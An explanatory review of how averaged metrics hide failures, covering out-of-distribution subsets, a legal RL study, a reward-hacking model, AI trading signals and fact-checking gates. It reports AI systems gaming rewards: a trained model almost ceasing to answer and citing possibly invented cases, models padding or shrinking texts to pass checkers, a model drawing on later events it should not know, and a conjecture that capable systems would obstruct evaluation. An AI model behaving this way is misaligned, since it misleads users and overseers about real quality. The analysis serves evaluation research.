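The team then searched the new data for a subset on which the correlation was negative, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the old settings tended to have lower accuracy on the subset. Their program, OODSelect, gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as low as possible for a subset of a given size. The team used some models for the search and others to test the result.

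Researchers found a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays on which the correlation was −0.60. For wildlife camera photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all the new images and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000. The photographs outside the subset looked more like the training data, showing bobcats in daylight in the centre of the picture, while those in the subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images.

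These subsets are not simply the hardest cases. The correlation was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong and strongly positive for random subsets.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, who says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The experiments support a weaker claim. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets on which models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.3 or lower with their accuracy in the old settings, from 6% for a collection of sketches to about three quarters for the X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 means that accuracy in the old settings accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, so the best model in the old settings will tend to be somewhat below average there, but it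 need not be the worst.

A correlation also does not show how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose one model is 1 point less accurate than another on 77% of the new X-rays and 10 points more accurate on the rest. It is about 1.5 points more accurate overall, and most hospitals would be right to choose it. If it were 10 points less accurate on the 77%, it would almost certainly be less accurate overall, so a hospital would see the problem in the overall accuracy.

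It is also unclear what the cases in the X-ray subset have in common. Jarvis reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs. But one label for such conditions applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new X-rays, so it describes the subset only loosely. The results are good evidence that an average can hide a reversal, but weaker evidence that a particular shortcut caused it. In their proceedings abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of cases.

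### Avoiding cases

The previous section showed that a system can raise its score by declining hard questions when the metric leaves out declined ones. If the metric rewards something other than correct answers, the system may not need to answer any questions to score well.

In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions of 16 kinds. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the model answered correctly or at all. During training the model wrote eight responses to each question, and the algorithm favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers then tested the model on 320 other questions.

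| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

A report that counted only answered questions would show a 10-point gain for a model that had almost stopped answering. That gain may be due to chance, because it is based on about 35 answers and the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the model gave only five answers after training.

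Sahoo and Shenk argue that a model that never answers does at least as well under this reward as one that answers. Two responses of equal length with the same citations and jargon get the same reward, whether or not they end in an answer. The reward therefore did not penalise the model for leaving the answer out, but this does not explain why the model did so.

The likely cause is the limit of 256 tokens per response (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The instructions put the answer at the end, and the reward gave credit for more words than could fit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably reached the limit before the answer. The researchers say they cannot tell this apart from a learned reluctance to answer. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish the two, since the missing answers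 should reappear if the limit had cut them off. In both cases training raised the proxy and lowered the target, but only the reluctance would be avoidance in the usual sense.

The results also do not show that the model avoided hard questions in particular. After training, it gave no answers to eight of the 16 kinds of question. Before training, its accuracy had been 47% on those eight and 53% on the other eight, a small difference with only 20 questions of each kind. The study used one model and one training run, so the exact numbers could easily change in a repeat.

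The reward also counted citations without checking that the cases existed. On the smaller test set, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic format check. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The researchers did not look the names up in a database, and their program had shortened some of them, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

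### Moving effort to cases with more weight

Even when a system answers every question and the scorer is accurate, the system can neglect a category if the test gives that category less weight than it deserves. Wang and Huang (2026) model this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* with a system that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality. In a real system, effort might be computing time while it answers or the share of training spent on a skill. The mathematics also applies when the dimensions are categories of cases.

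Suppose ordinary and rare cases matter equally to users, but ordinary cases make up 90% of the test. Suppose also that quality in each category is the square root of the share of effort devoted to it. Splitting the effort equally gives a quality of 0.71 in both, the best possible result for users. Now suppose the test determines 80% of the system's priorities, and the developers' real aims, which weight the two categories equally, determine the other 20%. Ordinary cases then get a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and rare cases get 0.18, so 95% of the effort goes to ordinary cases. Quality becomes 0.98 on ordinary cases and 0.21 on rare ones. The test score rises from 0.71 to 0.90, while the equally weighted average falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

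If rare cases really were only a tenth as important as the total, moving effort away from them would be an improvement.

### The argument that neglect is inevitable

Wang and Huang use this model to argue that some gaming is unavoidable, whatever training method developers choose. Their main result rests on four premises:

- Quality has more than one dimension, such as accuracy, clarity and safety.
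- The evaluation covers only some of these dimensions.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, since training would otherwise achieve nothing.
- Effort is limited, so spending more on one dimension leaves less for others.

They also assume that the system acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, whose weights mix the evaluation's weights with the developers' real ones. If the evaluation accounts for a share λ of the mixture, an unmeasured dimension keeps only 1 − λ of its real weight, while a measured dimension keeps that much and gains some from the evaluation. Unmeasured dimensions therefore never get more effort than they should and usually get less, so total quality is lower than it could have been.

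The first, third and fourth premises are hard to dispute for any complex task. The second is stronger than it seems, because the proof needs some dimensions to have no effect on the score, and even in a short evaluation every dimension can affect the score. Wang and Huang claim that a judge who considers everything but reports one number still controls only one dimension. But in their model, the developers' true aim is also one number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, so a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Wahi similarly argues that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a given task.

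Unpredictable checks weaken the premise further. A teacher who examines three topics out of 30 gives students a reason to study all 30 if they can't guess which three will come up. Developers can likewise choose at random which dimensions or categories to score in each round of training. Each round covers only some of them, but over many rounds they all affect the reward. The conclusion will often be true because real evaluations do leave things out, but it doesn't follow merely from their being finite.

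The result compares the optimised system with an ideal division of effort, not with the system before training, so it does not show that optimisation makes unmeasured quality worse. Training that doubles the useful effort available could improve every dimension and still favour the measured ones. The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does not improve the others. Better reasoning, for example, may improve both a measured dimension such as accuracy and an unmeasured one such as clarity. Wang and Huang say that such spillovers would reduce the neglect of unmeasured dimensions without removing it, but they do not prove this.

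For practical use, they propose a distortion index, which divides the weight a dimension has in the system's behaviour by the weight it should have. They claim that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured dimension gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. This is not always true. For example, if three equally important dimensions have indices of 10, 1.1 and 0.5, and quality is again the square root of effort, the second gets about 1% of the effort instead of a third, because the first takes nearly all of it. The index is reliable only for the dimension with the highest value, which gets too much effort, and the one with the lowest, which gets too little.

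Weights also don't reliably predict which part of a reward will increase most when some parts are easier to increase than others. In the legal study, length had the smallest weight in the reward, 0.3 compared with 1.0 for citations, yet it rose the most relative to its spread, probably because adding words is easier than adding citations.

Wang and Huang's second result concerns systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It also assumes that many pairs of tools create a new way to fail, for example when the system passes bad search results to a calculation. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so unless evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. The counting is correct, but it gives every dimension equal weight. An evaluation that covers the few combinations users rely on could miss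 most pairs and still catch most of the harm. Wang and Huang also conclude that gaming must get steadily worse as coverage shrinks, which their first result does not establish.

They also suggest that a sufficiently capable system would put some effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, and that past this threshold more capability could make the outcome worse for its developers. They label both claims conjectures. A proof would still need to show that the net benefit of such manipulation keeps rising with capability. The conjectures also assume that evaluation coverage never increases as systems become more capable. That is plausible if the evaluator stays the same, since longer and more complex outputs are harder to check, but developers can also use more capable models as evaluators.

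## Trading signals that rank well overall and fail by sector, size or period

Investment firms use AI systems to forecast which stocks will do better than others, and they want forecasts that work in the future on stocks they can afford to trade. Developers can only measure how well the forecasts fitted past returns, and they usually report this as one number averaged over hundreds of stocks and several years. A good average can come entirely from a few sectors, very small companies, or years covered by the system's training data.

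### From scores to a ranking

A signal is a formula or program that scores every stock on a given date, using information such as past prices, trading volumes and company accounts. A simple signal is the day's price change divided by the opening price. According to *AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that searches for such formulas, investors put each date's scores on a common scale, then buy high-scoring stocks and sell short low-scoring ones. Selling short means borrowing a stock, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls.

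The rank information coefficient (rank IC) measures how well a signal orders stocks by their later returns. For each date, researchers rank the stocks by score and by later return and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks, then average these correlations over all dates. A value of 1 means that the two orders always agree, −1 that one is always the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated on average. Good signals have values much closer to 0 than to 1. *AlphaPROBE* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of producing signals for large Chinese companies, and the best had a rank IC of 0.072 with returns over the next 20 trading days. An investor can still make money from such a weak relation by trading on it across many stocks and dates.

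Researchers also divide the average of the daily correlations by their standard deviation. A signal whose correlation is close to 0.05 every day gets a high ratio, while one that alternates between 0.35 and −0.25 has the same average but a ratio of only 0.17. Researchers can use the ratio to detect a signal that is unsteady over time, but not one that fails in a particular sector, because each day's correlation is calculated across all the stocks together.

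Guo and colleagues compare this ratio to a t-statistic, the usual measure of whether an average differs from zero by more than chance. The comparison can mislead when return periods overlap. Their best signal for large companies has a ratio of 0.47 over a three-year test of about 725 trading days. If the days were independent, the t-statistic would be 0.47 × √725, or about 12.6. But 20-day returns that start on neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 days, so the test contains only about 36 separate 20-day periods. That gives a t-statistic of about 2.8, which is still decent evidence but much weaker.

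A third measure, the return gap, is the average return of the top fifth of stocks by score minus that of the bottom fifth. It is closer to what an investor earns, but it doesn't depend on how the stocks in the middle are ordered.

Trading signals with a higher rank IC can earn lower returns. In tests by Chen and colleagues on 300 large Chinese companies, an earlier search system called AlphaGen had a rank IC of 0.057 and earned 4.0% a year in a simulated portfolio, while a genetic algorithm had a rank IC of 0.028 and earned 6.8%. On American stocks, the genetic algorithm's rank IC was 0.002, yet it earned 13.4% a year against AlphaGen's 10.3%. One possible reason is that a portfolio holds only some of the stocks, usually those with extreme scores, while rank IC depends on the order of all of them.

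### Reports that leave out the sign

Some systems use the absolute value of the average correlation, which turns −0.05 into 0.05. AlphaPROBE does this in its published results, and AlphaSAGE does it in the reward for its search, using a correlation of the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Guo and colleagues argue that a consistently negative correlation is also predictive, since an investor can reverse the signal and buy the stocks with the lowest scores.

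Reporting the absolute value of a signal's average correlation is right if the investor knows in advance whether to follow the signal or bet against it. Suppose the average correlation was 0.05 in the years used to develop the signal and −0.05 in the test years. An investor who followed the signal would probably have lost money in the test years, but a report of absolute values would show 0.05 for both periods.

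Taking absolute values does little harm during a search, because both systems later combine their formulas by regression, which can give a formula a negative weight. The overall sign of the AlphaPROBE results is also clear, because the paper keeps the sign of the ratio to variability and all the published ratios are positive. But absolute values can mislead in a breakdown by sector or year. A signal with a correlation of 0.05 in one sector and −0.05 in another would look equally good in both.

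Even when the sign is kept, a rise in rank IC from a negative value towards zero can be mistaken for progress. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, used a language model to turn technical indicators into scores. For indicators of momentum (recent price trends), rank IC rose from −0.019 to 0.001. The original indicators had a weak but statistically significant negative relation to later returns, so an investor could have reversed them and used them. The language model's scores had almost no relation to returns. Jeon and Lee point out that such a rise can come from removing a misleading signal, without adding any power to predict.

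### A signal that is right about sectors and wrong about stocks

Suppose a signal covers six stocks in two sectors. Rank 6 is the highest, and each stock's return in percent equals its return rank.

| Stock | Sector | Signal rank | Return rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | 6 | 4 |
| B | One | 5 | 5 |
| C | One | 4 | 6 |
| D | Two | 3 | 1 |
| E | Two | 2 | 2 |
| F | Two | 1 | 3 |

In each sector the two ranks differ by 2, 0 and −2, so the squared differences over all six stocks add up to 16. The rank correlation is

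1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54.

Within each sector the rank correlation is −1, because the signal puts the three stocks in exactly the wrong order. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, with correlations in place of success rates.

The overall correlation is positive because the signal ranks all of sector one above all of sector two, and sector one did better. The difference between the sectors contributes 0.77 to the correlation, and the order within them contributes −0.23. A signal that gave every stock in a sector the same score would have a correlation of 0.88, so ranking stocks within each sector made the signal worse.

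The overall return gap does not reveal the problem. An investor who buys the two stocks with the highest scores, A and B, and sells short the two with the lowest, E and F, earns 4.5% − 2.5% = 2%. An investor who instead buys the highest-scoring stock in each sector, A and D, and sells short the lowest-scoring, C and F, loses 2% (2.5% − 4.5% = −2%).

A verifier can find this failure by subtracting each sector's average from both the scores and the returns, then recomputing the correlation. In the example, the result is −1. The same calculation works for company size or any other category.

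An investor could still legitimately use this signal to choose which sectors to own, since it was right about sector one. The developer should present it as a sector forecast, and the investor's rules must allow large bets on particular sectors. A fund that promises to hold every sector in the same proportion as the market cannot use the sector forecast, and would be left with the part of the signal that loses money.

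A claim of skill at picking sectors must also be tested on sector forecasts, which are scarce. With 500 stocks in 11 sectors, a stock-picking signal makes hundreds of forecasts a month, while a sector signal makes only 11. One sector can also outperform for years, so successive months may add little new evidence. The six-stock example contains only one sector forecast, which a coin toss would get right half the time.

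### A sentence in the prompt that improved only past results

A signal can also fail by period. A language model that rates a company's prospects for 2022 may have learned from its training data how the company's shares did that year. This hindsight can improve results only for dates before the model's knowledge cutoff, so it cannot help an investor using the signal on new data.

Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found that one sentence in a prompt can increase this effect. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. The model read transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls and rated each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1 for a given month between January 2022 and December 2024. It rated each transcript under two prompts, which were identical except that one added a sentence stating that the score would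 go into a regression to predict that month's stock returns.

Each month they sorted the companies into fifths by score and measured the return gap.

| Average monthly return gap | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| With the added sentence | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Without it | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test before the cutoff, but not after it. Over all 36 months, the averages were roughly 1.85% with the sentence and 1.56% without it. A developer who looked only at the whole period would choose the prompt with the sentence, even though nearly all of its advantage comes from months that the model's training data could have covered. Adding the sentence is a form of gaming that requires no training, because it raises the past score without improving the forecasts.

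The extra return before the cutoff came from the stocks the model rated highest. The top fifth earned 0.661% a month with the sentence and 0.095% without it. The bottom fifth lost 0.891% a month with the sentence and 0.974% without it, so selling those stocks short earned slightly less with the sentence.

The prompt without the sentence was a necessary control because the gap was larger after the cutoff with both prompts. If hindsight helps a signal, its results should get worse once the hindsight is gone. With only the fuller prompt, the researchers would have seen the gap rise from 1.552% to 2.269% and could easily have concluded that hindsight played no part. The control shows that sentiment scores in general worked better in the later months, perhaps because the market was different, and that the gap grew less with the sentence (0.717 percentage points) than without it (1.170 points).

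The control does not remove all hindsight. Both prompts named the company and the month, so the model may have used memorized information in both cases. The experiment measures only how much the added sentence increased the effect.

Cao and colleagues also ran a regression for each month, predicting returns from a company's position in the control ranking and from how far the added sentence moved the company up or down. The movement helped to predict returns before the cutoff, with a coefficient of 0.682, but not after it, when the coefficient was 0.000. The difference is only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). The coefficient for the control ranking hardly changed, from 1.279 before the cutoff to 1.273 after, which suggests that hindsight contributed little to it.

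A similar experiment on company earnings is less clear on that last point. The model rated how much competition a company faced, and the researchers used the rating to predict earnings per share. Telling the model this purpose again helped only before the cutoff. But the control rating also predicted earnings less well after the cutoff. Its coefficient shrank from −0.457 to −0.117 (p = 0.083 for the change). Either hindsight had also improved the control rating, or competition had less effect on earnings in the later period.

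To see what the model was doing, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example, GPT-5 had to rate First Republic, an American bank, for April 2023 using a call on 24 April. Regulators seized the bank on 1 May. With the added sentence, the model cited the bank's "failure on May 1, 2023" in its reasoning and gave a score of −0.55. Without the sentence, it discussed only the call and gave 0.3. This is direct evidence that the model can use later events, but one example does not show how often it does.

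### Three further tests of hindsight

Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, to check whether the effect was particular to one model. The coefficient for the added sentence was 0.849 before the cutoff and −0.016 after it, and the difference was again just significant (p = 0.047). The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. However, they describe their data as ending in December 2024, before Gemini's cutoff, and do not state which later months the Gemini test used, so readers cannot tell how long the post-cutoff period was.

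The researchers also tested whether the model needs to be told the purpose directly. They put a short conversation before the control prompt, in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model answered. Nothing connected this conversation to the rating task. The coefficient was 0.709 before the cutoff, about the same as with the added sentence, and 0.096 after the cutoff. A developer who discusses a trading idea with a model and then asks for ratings in the same conversation could therefore get the same misleading improvement.

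Finally, Cao and colleagues tried to stop the effect with an instruction. They told the model to choose the score it thought would best predict returns, look for places where that score relied on hindsight, and correct for them. The coefficient before the cutoff fell by about 45%, to 0.373. They conclude that the instruction weakens the bias without removing it.

The evidence for what remains is weak, since 0.373 is significant only at the 10% level and does not differ significantly from the value after the cutoff (p = 0.157). The reduction is also uncertain, because the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.299 and 0.214 and the paper does not test whether the coefficients differ. The instruction may also have been less effective because it first asked for the score that best predicts returns. A developer should not rely on such an instruction, but the experiment does not show that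 a better one would fail.

The paper attributes this to human feedback during training, which it says teaches models to be useful for whatever purpose a prompt mentions. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it because they compare prompts, not training methods. Either way, developers should keep the purpose out of the prompt and the earlier conversation, and judge the signal on months after the cutoff.

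### Profits from stocks that are hard to trade

Before language models became common in this field, researchers had found that machine-learning signals earned much of their profit from a few kinds of stock. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker report in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) that excluding very small companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high market volatility reduces profits considerably.

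*Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* gives monthly figures for American stocks from 1987 to 2017. A neural network predicted each stock's return for the next month, and the researchers compared the 10% of stocks with the highest predictions to the 10% with the lowest. Each stock in a group had the same weight, regardless of company size.

| Stocks included | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Gap | Gap after adjusting for six known factors |
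|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.121% | 2.349% | 2.470% | 2.236% |
| Without very small companies | 0.274% | 1.517% | 1.243% | 0.353% |
| Companies with a credit rating | 0.056% | 1.431% | 1.374% | 0.652% |
| Rated companies, without periods around a downgrade | 1.103% | 1.770% | 0.667% | −0.026% |

Leaving out very small companies halves the gap. These companies made up about 64% of the stocks in 1987 and 39% in 2017, but a much smaller share of the market's total value. The last column excludes the returns an investor could have earned from six well-known patterns, such as the tendency of stocks that have risen recently to keep rising. For the larger companies, only 0.353% a month is left, so most of the network's profit on them came from patterns investors could have followed without it.

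Part of the halving comes from the training data, which a developer can change. Small companies had supplied many of the training examples, and the network had learned what worked for them. When the researchers trained it only on the larger companies, the gap for those companies rose from 1.243% to 1.505%.

The figures without downgrades show where the profit came from, but they understate what the signal could earn. The researchers removed each company from 12 months before its credit rating fell until 12 months after, which no investor could do, because nobody knows a year ahead which ratings will fall. Most of the change is in the lowest tenth, whose return rises from 0.056% to 1.103% a month. The network had apparently made much of its profit by predicting losses at companies heading for a downgrade. That could be real skill, and removing those companies with hindsight takes away some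 of its best forecasts.

In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on small companies. They trained a program on different inputs, more than 18,000 measures calculated from company accounts, and tested it on returns from 1987 to 2019. The return gap was 0.95% a month when every stock had equal weight and 0.40% when larger companies had more weight.

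Both figures are less than half of the 2.14% and 0.99% reported in an earlier study that used the same type of program with hand-picked inputs. The program was not at fault, because Li and colleagues could match the high returns of earlier work when they used inputs from published research. Many published inputs became known only years after the start of the test data, so the researchers who chose them had hindsight even though the program did not. Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, since Li and colleagues cite an estimate that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print lucky results, inflates the returns of published signals by only about 12%. They attribute much of the difference to human expertise in choosing inputs.

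### Are hard-to-trade stocks really mispriced?

These signals may be profitable in small and distressed companies because those companies' stocks really are mispriced. Professional investors avoid stocks that are expensive to buy or difficult to sell short, so mistakes in their prices last longer. A good signal should then work best in those stocks. Avramov and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that machine learning identifies mispriced stocks, and that its signals are profitable in recent years and when investors only buy stocks and don't sell short.

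If the claim is only that the signal predicts returns, a concentration of successful forecasts in small companies shows where the signal is useful and is not a sign of gaming. If the claim is that investors can earn the reported gap in returns, trading costs also matter. Avramov and colleagues find that reasonable trading costs reduce performance further, because the strategies trade often and take extreme positions.

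As a rough example, suppose an investor puts $100 into the highest tenth, sells short $100 of the lowest tenth, and replaces half of each every month. Replacing a stock takes two trades, so the investor trades $200 of stock a month. If trading larger companies costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the monthly gap of 1.243% falls to about 1.04%. If trading costs average 1% when very small companies are included, the gap of 2.470% falls to 0.47%. The signal with the smaller gap is the better investment whenever the average cost for all stocks is above roughly 0.7%. These costs are assumptions, and they leave out the fee for borrowing stocks to sell short, which can be high for distressed companies.

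Frequent trading can make a signal unprofitable even in large companies' stocks. Jeon and Lee tested a simple strategy that held the 20 S&P 500 stocks their system scored highest. It traded stock worth 139% of the portfolio every day. At their assumed cost of 0.1% of the value traded, trading cost 0.139% of the portfolio a day, or about 35% a year. After costs, the strategy lost money, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of −1.17.

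Testing the mispricing argument therefore requires measuring profit after costs in each category of stock. If the signal is still profitable in small companies after realistic costs, it is useful there, though probably only for small sums, because large orders would move the prices. If it is not, the price errors may still be real, but the reported gap overstates what the signal is worth to an investor.

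### Newer AI-generated signals by size and period

Recent systems show the same tendency to rank small companies more accurately. Guo and colleagues tested nine methods on three groups of Chinese stocks from July 2022 to June 2025. AlphaPROBE's rank IC was 0.072 for large companies, 0.088 for medium-sized ones and 0.114 for small ones. Rank IC rose in the same order for all eight other methods, including a set of formulas written by human experts, so the cause is probably the stocks rather than AI. AlphaPROBE's simulated annual return was also lowest for large companies, at 7.5%, but it was slightly higher for medium-sized companies (17.5%) than for small ones (16.7%).

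Results can also change between tests. The AlphaSAGE paper reported a rank IC of 0.094 for its system on large Chinese companies, but Guo and colleagues got 0.063 when they ran it again. The first paper's test period was 2022 to 2024, and the second's was July 2022 to June 2025. Several researchers worked on both papers, so a careless rerun of a rival's system is a less likely explanation. The drop may come from the different months or from other differences in the setup, and the published averages are not enough to separate these effects.

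Jeon and Lee directly compare two periods. Their system, BlindTrade, replaces company names with codes so that the language model cannot recall how a company did. Four AI agents score the S&P 500 stocks, one program combines the scores, and another sets how much of each stock to hold. The main test covered January to August 2025. For a longer test that also included 2024, they trained the system on data up to the end of 2023 and changed some settings.

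| Test | BlindTrade's Sharpe ratio | S&P 500 fund's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, January to August 2025 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Longer test, January 2024 to August 2025 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 2024 only | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| January to August 2025 only | 1.02 | 0.54 |

BlindTrade easily beat the fund in the main test but did worse over the longer period. A simple rule that chose 20 stocks by momentum and volatility had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over that period. The fund's ratio for 2025 should be the same in both tests, so the two calculations must also differ in some detail that the paper does not explain.

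Jeon and Lee conclude that BlindTrade suits volatile markets and does less well when prices rise steadily. The results fit that conclusion but include only one period of each kind. Their main result is a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22, where 0.22 is the variation between 20 training runs tested on the same 145 days. The true uncertainty is larger, because that figure leaves out how much the result might change in another seven months. As a rough guide, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.3 here. The comparison with the fund is somewhat more precise, because both held American stocks on the same days, but seven months is still a short test.

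### How many studies keep an untouched test period

A fair test uses a period that had no influence on the signal's design. BlindTrade's main test did not quite meet this condition. Jeon and Lee kept only the AI-generated inputs that still looked informative on held-out data, and they report such a check for 2025. If they used 2025 returns to choose the inputs, those returns were no longer a fully independent test. This is a mild case of the selection effect that comes from choosing the best of many candidates.

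*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to September 2026 on trading systems built with language models. Of the 80 studies that tested a system's trades, 50 reported a split that kept earlier and later data apart, and only 47 reported trading costs. The number with an untouched test period is probably below 50, because a study can report a split and still use the later data to choose inputs or settings. Some of the other 30 may have kept such a period without describing it.

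Only 2 of the 19 studies from the survey's first search reported a split, compared with 48 of the 61 from its second. Xia and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a trend. They used different databases for the two searches and checked the first group more thoroughly.

Besides splitting the data by date, a test of a signal that uses a language model must begin after the model's knowledge cutoff. Otherwise, the model may already know the results. BlindTrade used a version of Gemini 2.5, so its 2025 test largely meets this condition, but its 2024 test does not. It did better in 2025, although knowing the results in advance would have favored 2024. Hiding the company names may have helped, but Jeon and Lee did not test this by running the system with the real names.

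## Fact-checking gates that pass weak text

A fact-checking gate blocks an AI-written text if sources support too few of its claims. Developers also use such programs to compare models and to reward them during training. Often nobody checks a text again after it passes, so readers get whatever errors the gate missed.

### How a gate turns a text into a score

A typical gate works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims.
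2. A search program looks for passages about each claim, on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. The gate divides the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, T. The result, S/T, is the text's factual precision.
5. The gate releases the text if its factual precision reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

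The third step compares a claim with the passages found, so a true claim fails if the search finds nothing about it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same claims from AI-written biographies twice, first with web search results and then with only the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, and the factual precision of long biographies fell by about 20 points.

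Factual precision also ignores how much a text covers. Researchers therefore add a measure of recall, which compares S with a fixed number K of supported claims that they expect from a full answer:

recall at K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and factual precision. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, sources support 17 of them, and K is 20. The table shows how three different edits change its scores.

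| Version of the summary | S | T | Factual precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 20 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Without the three unsupported claims | 17 | 17 | 100% | 85% | 92% |
| With only the five safest claims | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| With 40 obvious true claims added | 57 | 60 | 95% | 100% | 97% |

All three edits get the summary past a 95% threshold, but only the first improves it. F1@20 is low for the five-claim version but highest for the padded version, which still contains all three unsupported claims. In general, a text with U unsupported claims passes a threshold t once it has at least U/(1 − t) claims in total, which is 3/0.05 = 60 here.

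F1@K also depends on K, which researchers often set to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change every other model's score. In one set of biographies that Amatya and colleagues scored, an untrained model's F1@K was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. Scores from two reports are comparable only if both used the same K.

### Writing less

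FAITH, one of five training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, is an extreme case of passing by making fewer claims. It trains language models on short answers to quiz questions, though its developers present it as a general way to make models more factual. After training, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

These three-word biographies scored 37.4% on factual precision, the highest of any method compared and slightly above the untrained model's 35.1%. But they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, down from 12.0 before training, and F1@20 fell from 0.37 to about 0.04.

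A gate also needs a rule for texts that make no claims, because S/T is then 0/0. On a set of general factual questions, most of FAITH's answers contained no claim that the checker could extract. Scoring those answers as zero gave a factual precision of 10.1%, while leaving them out gave 78.1%.

### Stating the obvious

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that padding could easily inflate scores on the metrics of the time. They trained Mistral 7B to write biographies in two bad styles. One consisted of statements that are true of almost anyone, and the other repeated a few safe facts in different words. They scored the results with FActScore, a widely used program that checks biographies against Wikipedia.

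| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after training on obvious statements. In another test, the researchers inserted false facts into normal biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

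Their remedy, Core, filters claims between the first and second steps of the gate. When one claim implies another, Core counts at most one of them, so a paraphrase adds no credit. It also gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the estimated probability that the claim is true given only basic facts such as "this is a person". A claim that someone exists has a weight near zero, while a claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. Core selects the compatible set of claims with the largest total weight, and the gate computes factual precision on that set. With Core, GPT-2's score for obvious statements drops from 82.2% to 0.7%.

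The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, it reduced the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so a developer who adds Core to a gate has to choose the threshold again. Core also depends on other language models to judge which claims imply each other and which are obvious.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to cheat, so their results show that padding works but not that a system would discover it on its own. A system could also get past both of Core's main filters with claims that are specific, new and true but irrelevant to the question. Core has an optional relevance check meant to catch such claims.

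### True claims about something else

Training on a factuality score can lead a model to add such claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2026; first posted August 2025) describes an early example. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

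To prevent this, they designed a reward with three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first part is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

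Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the untrained model's answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

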